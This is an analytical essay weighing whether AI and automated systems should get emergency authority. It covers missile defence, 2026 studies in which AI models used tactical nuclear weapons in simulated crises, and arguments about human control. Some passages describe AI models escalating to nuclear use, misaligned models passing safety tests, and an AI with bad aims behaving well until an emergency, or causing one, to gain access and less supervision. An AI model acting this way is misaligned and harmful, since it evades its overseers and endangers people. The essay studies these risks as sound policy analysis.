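O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, replied that an American dead hand "should remain a dead issue". A faster decision doesn't help if the sensors miss the missile, and several of the weapons that worry Lowther and McGiffin are hard to detect. More sensitive sensors would produce more false alarms. Submarines at sea can also retaliate hours after an attack, so deterrence depends less on the president's six minutes to decide than on whether orders can still reach the submarines.

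The proposal would also put detection and response in the same system. Hart and Goldwater recommended that one command decide whether the country is under attack and another decide how to respond, and they found nobody in the military who disagreed. An automated system could preserve some of that separation by using different equipment for each step, but a high-confidence error in detection would still pass directly to the response step.

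### Intercepting missiles

Missile defence requires decisions as quick as those about nuclear retaliation, but acting on a false warning usually just wastes an interceptor. Suppose an unanswered missile causes a loss of 100 and a wasted interceptor a loss of 0.1. Firing is then better than doing nothing whenever the chance that the missile is real exceeds about 0.1%. Interception can also prevent the damage from the incoming missile, which retaliation can't.

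Armed forces already let defensive weapons fire under human supervision. The Phalanx gun on US warships can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile by itself once the crew puts it in automatic mode. The crew mainly decides when to switch it on, which directions it may fire in and when to stop it.

A false activation does more harm when friendly aircraft are nearby, as the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 showed. If it would do 50 units of harm instead of 0.1, the probability of a real attack needed to justify activation rises from 0.1% to 33%. A commander can lower this threshold by keeping aircraft out of the area or limiting the weapon to targets that move in ways no aircraft can. An attacker may also try to cause false activations, since cheap decoys can use up a defender's interceptors before the real missiles arrive.

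Interception from space is harder to classify. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for a missile shield, now called Golden Dome, that includes interceptors in orbit. They would hit a missile while its engines were still burning, which lasts roughly three to five minutes for an intercontinental missile. Detection and the interceptor's flight would take up much of that time, leaving little or no time for a person to approve the shot. The order does not require human approval.

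A false activation of an automatic missile shield in orbit could be much worse than a wasted interceptor. The shield could mistake a satellite launch, a crewed launch or a missile test for an attack, because all of them involve burning rocket engines. One of the four serious American alerts of 1979 and 1980 began with the launch of four real missiles in a Soviet submarine exercise. If an automatic shield had misread that launch, it would have attacked another nuclear power's forces in peacetime. The case for delegating a ship's last defence to an automated system therefore does not necessarily extend to orbit, although advance notice of launches could make mistakes less likely.

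### AI models in simulated nuclear crises

Two large experiments in 2026 tested what general AI models choose to do in nuclear crises. Work from 2024 had found that models escalated suddenly in war games and were more aggressive than human experts, but developers have since replaced those models.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. In each of 21 games, both sides moved at the same time, first announcing an intention and then choosing an action that did not have to match it. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The simulation occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one to represent an accident.

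Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when an accident worsened a choice that was already extreme. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. When one side took nuclear action, including threats, the other backed down only 25% of the time.

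In the result most relevant to emergencies, GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Payne concludes that a model that seems restrained when it has plenty of time may become aggressive when it does not. Because the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, the experiment can't fully separate their effect from that of other features of those scenarios. But anyone who wants to give a model emergency authority should test it under the time limits it would face.

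*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) trades realism for scale. It uses 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation, and varies which country is deciding and how the question describes the danger. Eight models answered each version five times by choosing from a short list of options, producing about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use between 8% and 23% of the time, and most of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it was also the most likely to choose no escalation at all. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. When the same question was asked five times with only the order of the options changed, all five answers agreed only 43% of the time.

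The two sets of figures contradict each other less than they appear to. Payne counted games in which a model used a nuclear weapon at least once, and games lasted about 16 turns on average. A model with a 5% chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would do so at least once in about 56% of 16-turn games. The models in Payne's study were also competing against an escalating rival, while those in the benchmark gave one piece of advice.

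Neither experiment shows how often a model would recommend a nuclear strike in reality. The models had only the information the researchers gave them, nobody could die, and the benchmark has no right answers for scoring their choices. All the models tested have newer successors. The inconsistency is still a serious problem for delegation, because officials can't approve a response in advance if the system may choose a different one when given the same facts again. Jensen and colleagues do not endorse using such models to make nuclear decisions, but warn that the models may shape the options that leaders see.

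### What governments have promised

According to Jensen and colleagues, all nine nuclear-armed states except North Korea and Israel have said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed the need for this human control. The United States had gone further in its 2022 nuclear policy review, promising to keep a person in the loop for actions critical to informing such a decision as well as carrying it out, which would cover warning systems as well as launch systems.

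US policy on other weapons is looser. The January 2023 version of the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require approval for each shot. It also exempts some supervised systems from its special senior review, including those that defend crewed bases and ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

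In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the business channel CNBC about a broader understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi. Bessent, who had returned from the talks, said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", which is a much narrower promise (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

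If the promise about "any military decisions" means that a person must approve each shot, it would rule out the automatic missile-defence modes that ships already use. If it covers only major actions, someone still has to decide whether shooting down another country's missile from orbit counts as one.

The word "involved" is just as vague. Under Lowther and McGiffin's proposal, a president would choose every response in advance and take no part on the day of the attack, yet supporters could say that a person had made the decision. A useful agreement would state whether someone must also confirm at the time that the attack is real.

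## The arguments for and against delegation, premise by premise

The main argument for delegating emergency decisions is that people would be harmed while a machine waited for approval, and the main argument against it is that letting machines act without waiting could weaken human control. Each argument has four premises, which are true of some systems but not others.

The safety argument runs as follows:

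1. Some emergencies move too fast for human judgement.
2. In those emergencies, the system makes fewer serious errors than a hurried person.
3. People can confine its authority to actions that do tolerable harm when taken by mistake.
4. Refusing to delegate is also a choice, and it has victims.

If all four premises hold for a particular emergency and action, an organisation should delegate that action. Few people defend the argument for machines in general. Sharma and Pursiainen accept it for balancing a power grid, and Lowther and McGiffin extend it to nuclear retaliation. In *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (Conn, 2017), a set of interviews about human control, the AI researcher Roman Yampolskiy said that relying on machines is acceptable as long as they decide as people would with enough intelligence, data and time. He added that nobody yet knows how to tell when they will decide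 differently.

### Emergencies that people could slow down

Auto-GCAS is the clearest support for the claim about speed, because any warning late enough for pilots to accept would come too late for them to act on, even with more training.

Cyberattacks may be moving in the same direction. In November 2026 someone attacked the computers of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) said that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, though the investigation was unfinished. It did not say how long the defenders had to respond.

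The best objection to the premise that emergencies leave people no time to decide is that people often control how fast an emergency unfolds. US stock exchanges normally pause trading for 15 minutes when the main share index falls 7% in a day, which gives traders time to think. A country with missile submarines at sea can retaliate hours after an attack, so its leaders don't have to decide immediately. An organisation that wants to delegate a decision because people have no time to make it should first find out whether it could give them more time.

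However, something usually has to act quickly to create that time. The exchanges' computers stop trading without human approval. The objection is therefore a good reason to delegate only a pause and not the final decision, but a weak reason to rule out delegation entirely.

### Familiar and unfamiliar emergencies

The Auto-GCAS flight tests and the NRC's planning figures both favour the machine, but they concern emergencies that engineers had defined in advance. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that in a truly surprising crisis neither AI nor human judgement is enough. AI can fail when events go beyond what its designers modelled. People under stress notice less and tolerate less complexity, but are still better at interpreting context and reframing a problem.

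The comparison therefore depends on what share of emergencies are unfamiliar. Suppose a system misses 0.1% of familiar emergencies and 50% of unfamiliar ones, while a hurried person misses 5% of familiar emergencies and 20% of unfamiliar ones.

| Share of emergencies that are unfamiliar | Missed by the system | Missed by the person |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 5.8% |
| 14% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
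| 30% | 15.1% | 9.5% |

With these invented figures, the system performs better as long as fewer than about one in seven emergencies are unfamiliar. An attacker can deliberately raise that share. The table also counts every miss as equally harmful, but unfamiliar emergencies may well be the worst kind.

Defenders of delegation can answer that a person who can't respond in time misses every emergency, familiar or not. This is true of a pilot about to hit a mountain. When people have a few minutes to respond, the company needs to measure how well the system and the staff each handle emergencies that are new to both.

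### Harm that people can tolerate

BART's trains slow down after an earthquake signal, and a mistaken slowdown delays passengers by a few minutes. Many emergency actions do similarly little harm when taken by mistake, so people can delegate them to a system that is sometimes wrong.

Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist, gave the best objection in Conn's interviews when he asked how anyone can delegate a task to an open-ended machine "without delegating everything". An employer who tells an employee to solve a problem doesn't add that the employee must not break the law or spend all the company's money, because the employee already knows that. A machine might not, and nobody can list every such assumption.

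The mandate partly addresses this problem by listing what the software may do, rather than everything it may not do. Software that can only block remote access can't spend the company's money, even if it misunderstands the situation. But a short list may leave out the action that would have worked.

This creates a tension within the safety argument, because an action that would do little harm if taken by mistake often does little to stop a serious emergency, and the emergencies that most need a fast response may also need a drastic one. Nuclear retaliation is an extreme example, since a leader may have only minutes to order it but no mistaken use is tolerable. The argument therefore fails in that case even if its premise about speed is true.

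### The victims of waiting

Auto-GCAS took three decades to reach service, and in the meantime pilots kept flying working aircraft into the ground. Some of them would probably have lived if the system had arrived sooner. People decided how much money and urgency to give the project, though nobody intended these deaths. An early version with poor maps might have killed other pilots, so the delay was not entirely wasted.

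A defender of human control can reply that causing a death is worse than failing to prevent one. Suppose an automated system would prevent ten deaths a year and cause one. If causing a death is twice as bad as failing to prevent one, delegation is still better. It becomes worse only if causing a death is more than ten times as bad.

It also matters who bears the risk. An F-16 pilot bears both the risk of a crash and the risk of a mistaken recovery, and can switch the system off. If a power company's software isolates its network by mistake, it might harm a patient who depends on electric equipment at home, never agreed to the arrangement, and would not have been affected by the suspected attack. The company owes that patient more than a system that does better on average. It could, for example, supply backup batteries before it lets the software isolate the network.

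### The argument for keeping control

The control argument has these premises:

1. Nobody can verify how a general AI model will act in rare situations.
2. Emergency authority relaxes checks when errors cost most.
3. Authority once given is hard to take back, because skills fade and institutions adapt.
4. A system or operator with bad aims gains by declaring emergencies.

Its most prominent current supporter is the UK Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. On 30 November 2026 he called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". According to the Prime Minister's Office, the first of four proposed guardrails is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.

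Burnham was mainly concerned with AI that builds its own successors, and the statement doesn't mention emergency systems. How it applies to them depends on when people must be able to step in. If people must be able to step in during every action, AI could never take an action that finishes in two seconds. If setting limits beforehand and reversing mistakes afterwards is enough, the principle allows a good deal of delegation.

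Other supporters apply the argument more narrowly. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research apply it to AI companies that hand their own research to AI agents. The Australian cybersecurity agency and its partners offer a practical version, advising that a person should approve any high-impact action by an agent.

### What nobody can verify

Burnham spoke the day after the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) sent him a letter about the risks. The institute said there were "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend (Faisal, 2026, *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). It also said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (The Straits Times, 2026, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

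Pistillo and colleagues note that standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus". If a test can't detect bad aims that were deliberately planted, passing it is weak evidence that a system has no bad aims that arose by accident. The rarity of emergencies makes this worse, because even an honest system needs thousands of trials to support a claim of very high reliability.

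The best reply is that the company only needs to know that the expected harm is lower with the machine than without it. It doesn't need a guarantee of how the machine will behave, since nobody can guarantee how a shift supervisor will behave in their first real attack either. The company can also reduce the expected harm from using the machine by limiting what it can do.

This argument is persuasive about ordinary errors, but copies of a model share the same flaws, whereas human supervisors differ. Suppose 200 plants each have their own supervisor, with an independent 1% chance of reacting disastrously. On average two plants fail, and the chance that all 200 do is practically zero. If all 200 instead use one model with a 1% chance of a hidden flaw that makes it fail everywhere, the average is still two plants, but there is a 1% chance of losing them all in the same week. That should matter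 a great deal to a national regulator, even though a company comparing the model with its own supervisor would see no difference.

### Fewer checks when mistakes cost most

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes how this happens in governments. Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer at Yale, was writing about terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. In the first days after an attack, the security services almost certainly know little about the plot, because otherwise they would have stopped it. They therefore make many mistakes, which courts are unlikely to correct. In 1944 the US Supreme Court upheld the wartime removal of Japanese Americans from their homes, in an opinion by Hugo Black, whom Ackerman calls a great civil libertarian.

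In an emergency, errors can become more common, harder to catch and more harmful, and these effects multiply. Suppose that in normal times 1% of decisions are wrong, reviewers catch 80% of the errors, and each missed error does 1 unit of harm. The average harm is 0.002 units per decision. If in an emergency 5% of decisions are wrong, reviewers catch 20% of the errors, and each missed error does 10 units of harm, the average is 0.4 units, or 200 times as much.

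A defender of delegation can reply that most of this increase comes from the emergency and would also affect a human decision-maker. Delegation removes only the approval step, which catches few errors when there are 20 seconds to decide. Other checks need not weaken. Sharma and Pursiainen point to an international technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, which covers non-AI safety functions for AI-controlled equipment. A simple circuit that prevents more than two blocks a day works equally well in a crisis.

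The reply fails for a system that gains powers in an emergency, such as an agent that can normally only read a network's logs but receives an administrator's password when it reports an attack. The reply works if the system's powers are always the same, so a company could avoid the problem by giving the agent a narrow emergency power all year and never widening it.

### Authority that nobody takes back

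Skills disappear gradually as staff leave. Suppose 20 people know how to run a power network by hand when a company automates the work, and each year a tenth of those remaining leave. About seven are left after ten years and two or three after twenty, all of them out of practice.

Institutions adapt in less visible ways. The company stops budgeting for a night shift, customers come to expect faster recovery, and other utilities make plans that depend on the automatic response. Each change is reasonable, but together they make the delegation harder to reverse.

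American emergency law shows how an authority can outlast its original purpose even when it has an expiry date. In November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, President Carter declared a national emergency and blocked Iranian government property. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, according to Little (2025). The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026) extended it for another year, on the grounds that relations had not returned to normal and work on the 1981 agreements was continuing.

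The emergency would lapse each year if nobody renewed it, but the president who uses its powers also renews it, so it has lasted 47 years. It was one of about 40 in force in January 2025. A power company's mandate for its software would have the same weakness if only the manager who benefits from the software had to renew it.

In reply, Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegation alone does not permanently remove human control, because people may still have the right to decide, other ways of doing the work, and institutions that can change the arrangement. Organisations sometimes take authority back. In 2003, while the war was still under way, the US Air Force forbade Patriot batteries to fire without permission, and after the 737 MAX crashes the FAA required much tighter limits on MCAS.

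In both cases, people had an alternative to the automated system. Coalition aircraft already controlled the sky over Iraq, and pilots can fly a 737 without MCAS. Whether people can take back authority therefore depends less on the mandate's wording than on whether the alternative still works. The company can test this by running the network without the software for a day each year.

### The Roman dictator and the rising majority

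The Roman Republic had a way of granting great power in a crisis and getting it back. The Senate could propose that the two consuls, the ordinary heads of government, appoint a dictator. In Ackerman's account, the consul who made the appointment could not choose himself, so consuls had good reason to resist unless the danger was real. The dictator served for at most six months, with no renewal. He also depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. Rome appointed about ninety dictators over three hundred years, and none stayed past the end of his term.

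However, a time limit works only while someone is strong enough to enforce it. More than a century after the original office fell out of use, Sulla and then Caesar revived the title of dictator, backed by their armies. Sulla took it without a fixed term, and Caesar eventually held it for life.

Ackerman thinks the Roman system is impractical now, since modern countries don't want to replace an experienced leader in the middle of a crisis. He proposes instead that a government should need more votes each time it extends an emergency. The table compares this proposal with an invented version for an electric company whose software has gained extra powers during an attack.

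| Ackerman's state of emergency | Votes needed in the legislature | The company's extra powers | Consent needed from five managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week, or two if the legislature is not sitting | None | First hour | None |
| Next two or three months | A majority | Next 12 hours | Three |
| Next two months | 60% | Next 12 hours | Four |
| Next two months | 70% | Each 12 hours after that | All five |
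| Each two months after that | 80% | | |

The rising threshold makes it steadily easier for a minority to end the emergency. It also encourages restraint from the start, because a government that will soon need its opponents' votes has a reason not to abuse its powers. Ackerman prefers this to a fixed limit like Poland's, which allows a single extension of 60 days, because officials may break the law if the danger outlasts the limit.

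South Africa uses a simpler form. Parliament can extend an emergency once by a simple majority, for up to three months, but each later extension needs a 60% majority. Ackerman notes that the ruling party then held 266 of 400 seats (66.5%), so it could have renewed an emergency indefinitely without votes from other parties. The company would have the same problem if all five managers reported to the person who bought the software. At least two of them should come from departments that suffer when the software acts.

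Voters also need independent information. Ackerman would give opposition parties a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. For an AI system, the equivalent would be a record of its actions that the system can't edit and that people outside the operating team review.

Voting rules can overcome an institution's reluctance to give up a power, but they can't restore lost skills. If nobody at the company can run the network by hand, all five managers will rightly vote to continue every time.

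### Who gains from an emergency

Leaders who want more power have a reason to declare emergencies. *Autocratization by Decree* studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. An annual risk of 4%, for example, would rise to 7%. Part of the link may exist because severe crises and ambitious leaders can cause both emergencies and democratic decline.

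The Israel Democracy Institute's *Autocratization and States of Emergency in Comparative Perspective* found a clear link between states of emergency and autocratization in South Korea, India, Hungary, Venezuela and Turkey. These five cases can show how governments abuse emergency powers, but not how often emergencies end without such abuse.

An AI system with bad aims would have a similar incentive if an emergency gave it more access or less supervision. An honest system would too if its developers had rewarded it for every attack it reported. Humans could also abuse an emergency. For example, a manager could declare a cyber emergency to lock out auditors and cite the software's alarm as the reason.

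When people can profit from emergencies, every alarm becomes less believable. Suppose a network suffers two real attacks a year and its alarm system also raises two false alarms by mistake, so half its alarms are real. If someone who profits from emergencies adds ten more false alarms, only one alarm in seven is real.

The best reply is to make emergencies unrewarding. If an alarm only stops staff from working remotely for an hour, a power-seeking model or a dishonest manager gains little by raising it, though an outside attacker who wants to disrupt the company may still benefit. The Roman rule worked partly because a consul who declared a crisis lost power to someone else. A company could likewise make any use of emergency powers trigger an outside review and reduce the operating team's freedom.

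### Separating the power to declare from the power to act

Designers could copy the Roman arrangement for AI by having one party declare the emergency and another respond to it. A person, a simple sensor or a second AI model could make the declaration.

A person is too slow to declare each attack as it happens, but can declare a period of alert beforehand, during which the software may act alone. A warship's crew does this by switching on its automatic gun, and a power company might do it when it hears of attacks on other utilities. If alerts cover ten days a year, the software can act alone less than 3% of the time, which removes most opportunities for false activations. However, the response to any attack that comes without warning is slower.

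A simple sensor is fast, and an AI model can't persuade it, though someone could still tamper with it. But it detects only the emergencies its engineers foresaw, and a company would want a general model mainly to handle unforeseen ones.

A second AI model could recognise more of them, but may share the first one's mistakes. If each model falsely detects an attack in 1% of cases and their errors are independent, both do so in 0.01% of cases. With the correlation of 0.391 that Kohli measured between models, the figure rises to about 0.4%, which is 40 times as high. That is still less than half the rate for a single model, so adding a second model helps with accidental errors. It would help much less if both models had the same bad aims.

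Whoever declares the emergency, a model with bad aims could behave well until a real emergency gives it authority, or it could cause an emergency itself. Separation restricts when the model can act, so the company still needs the mandate to restrict what it can do.

People may also avoid a burdensome procedure. Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022), in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, examined 853 declarations of emergency and classed 115, or 13%, as unlawful. Declarations were more likely to be unconstitutional where a second chamber of parliament had to approve them. This may be because more requirements give a government more ways to break the rules. But it is still a warning for companies, whose staff could give an agent a permanent administrator password to avoid ever declaring an emergency.

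A precise written trigger is useful, but it does not remove the need for a separate party to declare the emergency. Ackerman argues that legal definitions of an emergency restrain a president only if other people must also agree, because a president can always find lawyers to stretch the definition. A general AI model that interprets its own trigger may stretch it too, even without bad intentions.

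### Who is responsible when the machine is wrong

Some critics object to delegation even when the machine makes few mistakes, because nobody may be responsible for those it makes. Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued from the premise that people are responsible only for what they can control and foresee. A machine that learns may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Blaming either of them would then be unfair, and there is nobody else to blame.

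Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied this to a weapon that chooses its own targets and kills people who have surrendered. He argued that the programmers can't fairly be blamed if they warned that it would sometimes choose wrongly, and neither can the commander, who did not choose the target. Punishing the machine would be meaningless, because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, since a just war requires someone to answer for the deaths. The moral crumple zone is the reverse problem, in which the nearest operator gets blame that belongs elsewhere.

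One reply is that someone can be held responsible for deciding to deploy an unpredictable machine. If the power company's software cuts off a hospital, the shift supervisor has no time to prevent it and the supplier may have disclosed the risk, but the head of operations chose to accept that risk. The law can also make the company pay regardless of who was at fault. That compensates the victims, but it doesn't satisfy people who want to blame someone who deserves it.

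Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a fuller answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that people can control a system without approving each action, if it meets two conditions:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that matter to those reasons.
- **Tracing:** at least one person involved in its design or use understands what it can do, and accepts that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

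Auto-GCAS does well on both. Its engineers understood how it worked and took pilots' reasons into account when timing the recovery, so it does not intervene until a crash is imminent. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado did badly on both. Its definition of an enemy missile was so broad that it failed to distinguish a threat from a friendly aircraft, and the crew who had to decide did not understand that weakness.

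This account makes delegation compatible with responsibility, but it sets a demanding standard for a general AI model. Nobody can yet test well whether a model will track the right reasons in an unfamiliar emergency, so the verification problem applies here too. Tracing is easier to fake, because a company can name a manager in the mandate without making sure that the manager understands the system, which makes the manager a scapegoat.

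### Pressure from competitors

Organisations may delegate because their rivals do, whether or not delegation is a good idea. Pistillo and colleagues describe this in AI companies, where people are becoming the slowest part of the work. Anthropic reports that sessions with its model Claude spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so removing all of that waiting would make the sessions five times as fast.

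The temptation to drop human approvals grows with each one dropped. Suppose a project needs one hour of machine work and ten human approvals of an hour each. Dropping the first approval cuts the total from 11 hours to 10, a saving of 9%. Dropping the last cuts it from two hours to one, a saving of 50%. The last remaining approval therefore causes the largest proportional delay, and it may also be the most important. For now, according to Pistillo and colleagues, people at these companies still make the major decisions about whether to go ahead.

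Military rivals can push each other into automating decisions even when both would be better off keeping human approval. Suppose two countries each expect a loss of 2 if both keep human approval and, because of accidents, a loss of 4 if both automate. If only one automates, it loses 1 and the other loses 8. Whatever the other does, each country loses less by automating, so both automate and lose 4 instead of 2. Only an agreement that each country can verify would bring their losses back down to 2.

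This is a good argument for international rules of the kind Burnham wants, and it weakens the case for relying on each organisation's restraint. But competition encourages restraint when the organisation that delegates suffers from its own mistakes. An airline whose aircraft dive without cause loses passengers, and a utility that keeps cutting off its customers loses money.

A rival's speed alone is also a poor justification for delegation. Although a faster attacker leaves a defender less time to respond, a competitor who develops products faster does not create an emergency, even if managers describe it as one.

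### A pressure trip and a general AI model

The two arguments give different results for a reactor's pressure trip and for a general AI model that defends a power company's network.

| Premise | Pressure trip | General AI model |
|---|---|---|
| The emergency outruns human judgement | True of fast faults | True of some attacks |
| The system errs less than a hurried person | Well supported | Unknown in real emergencies |
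| Mistaken actions do tolerable harm | Yes, mostly lost production | Only if the mandate is narrow |
| Refusing to delegate has victims | Yes | Only if the model is accurate enough |
| Nobody can verify its behaviour in rare situations | Mostly false | True so far |
| Emergency authority relaxes checks | No, the same logic runs every day | Yes, if the model gains powers |
| Authority is hard to take back | True, but rarely a problem | True, and possibly dangerous |
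| Someone with bad aims gains from emergencies | Rarely, since the owner loses money | The model, its operator or an attacker might |

The premise about speed hardly changes between the two, because it depends on the emergency and not on the machine. The premises about what engineers can verify and how well the system compares with a person change most, and they are also the hardest to fix by writing a better mandate. A narrow mandate does much to make mistakes tolerable and reduce the rewards of an emergency, even if nobody understands the model any better.

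A company can also combine the two kinds of system. If an AI model can only trip a reactor, and the ordinary pressure trip still works independently, the model can't prevent a necessary shutdown. The worst it can do directly is shut the plant down unnecessarily. The safety argument then needs much weaker evidence about the model, provided that the country can manage without the plant's electricity.

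A company that can no longer work without an AI model has in effect given authority to future versions of it too, since the supplier may replace the model every six months. Authority is as hard to take back from a pressure trip, which automatically shuts down a power reactor when pressure leaves a set range, as from any AI model. No regulator would let a reactor run without one. This rarely matters, because the trip will apply the same rule next year as it does today.
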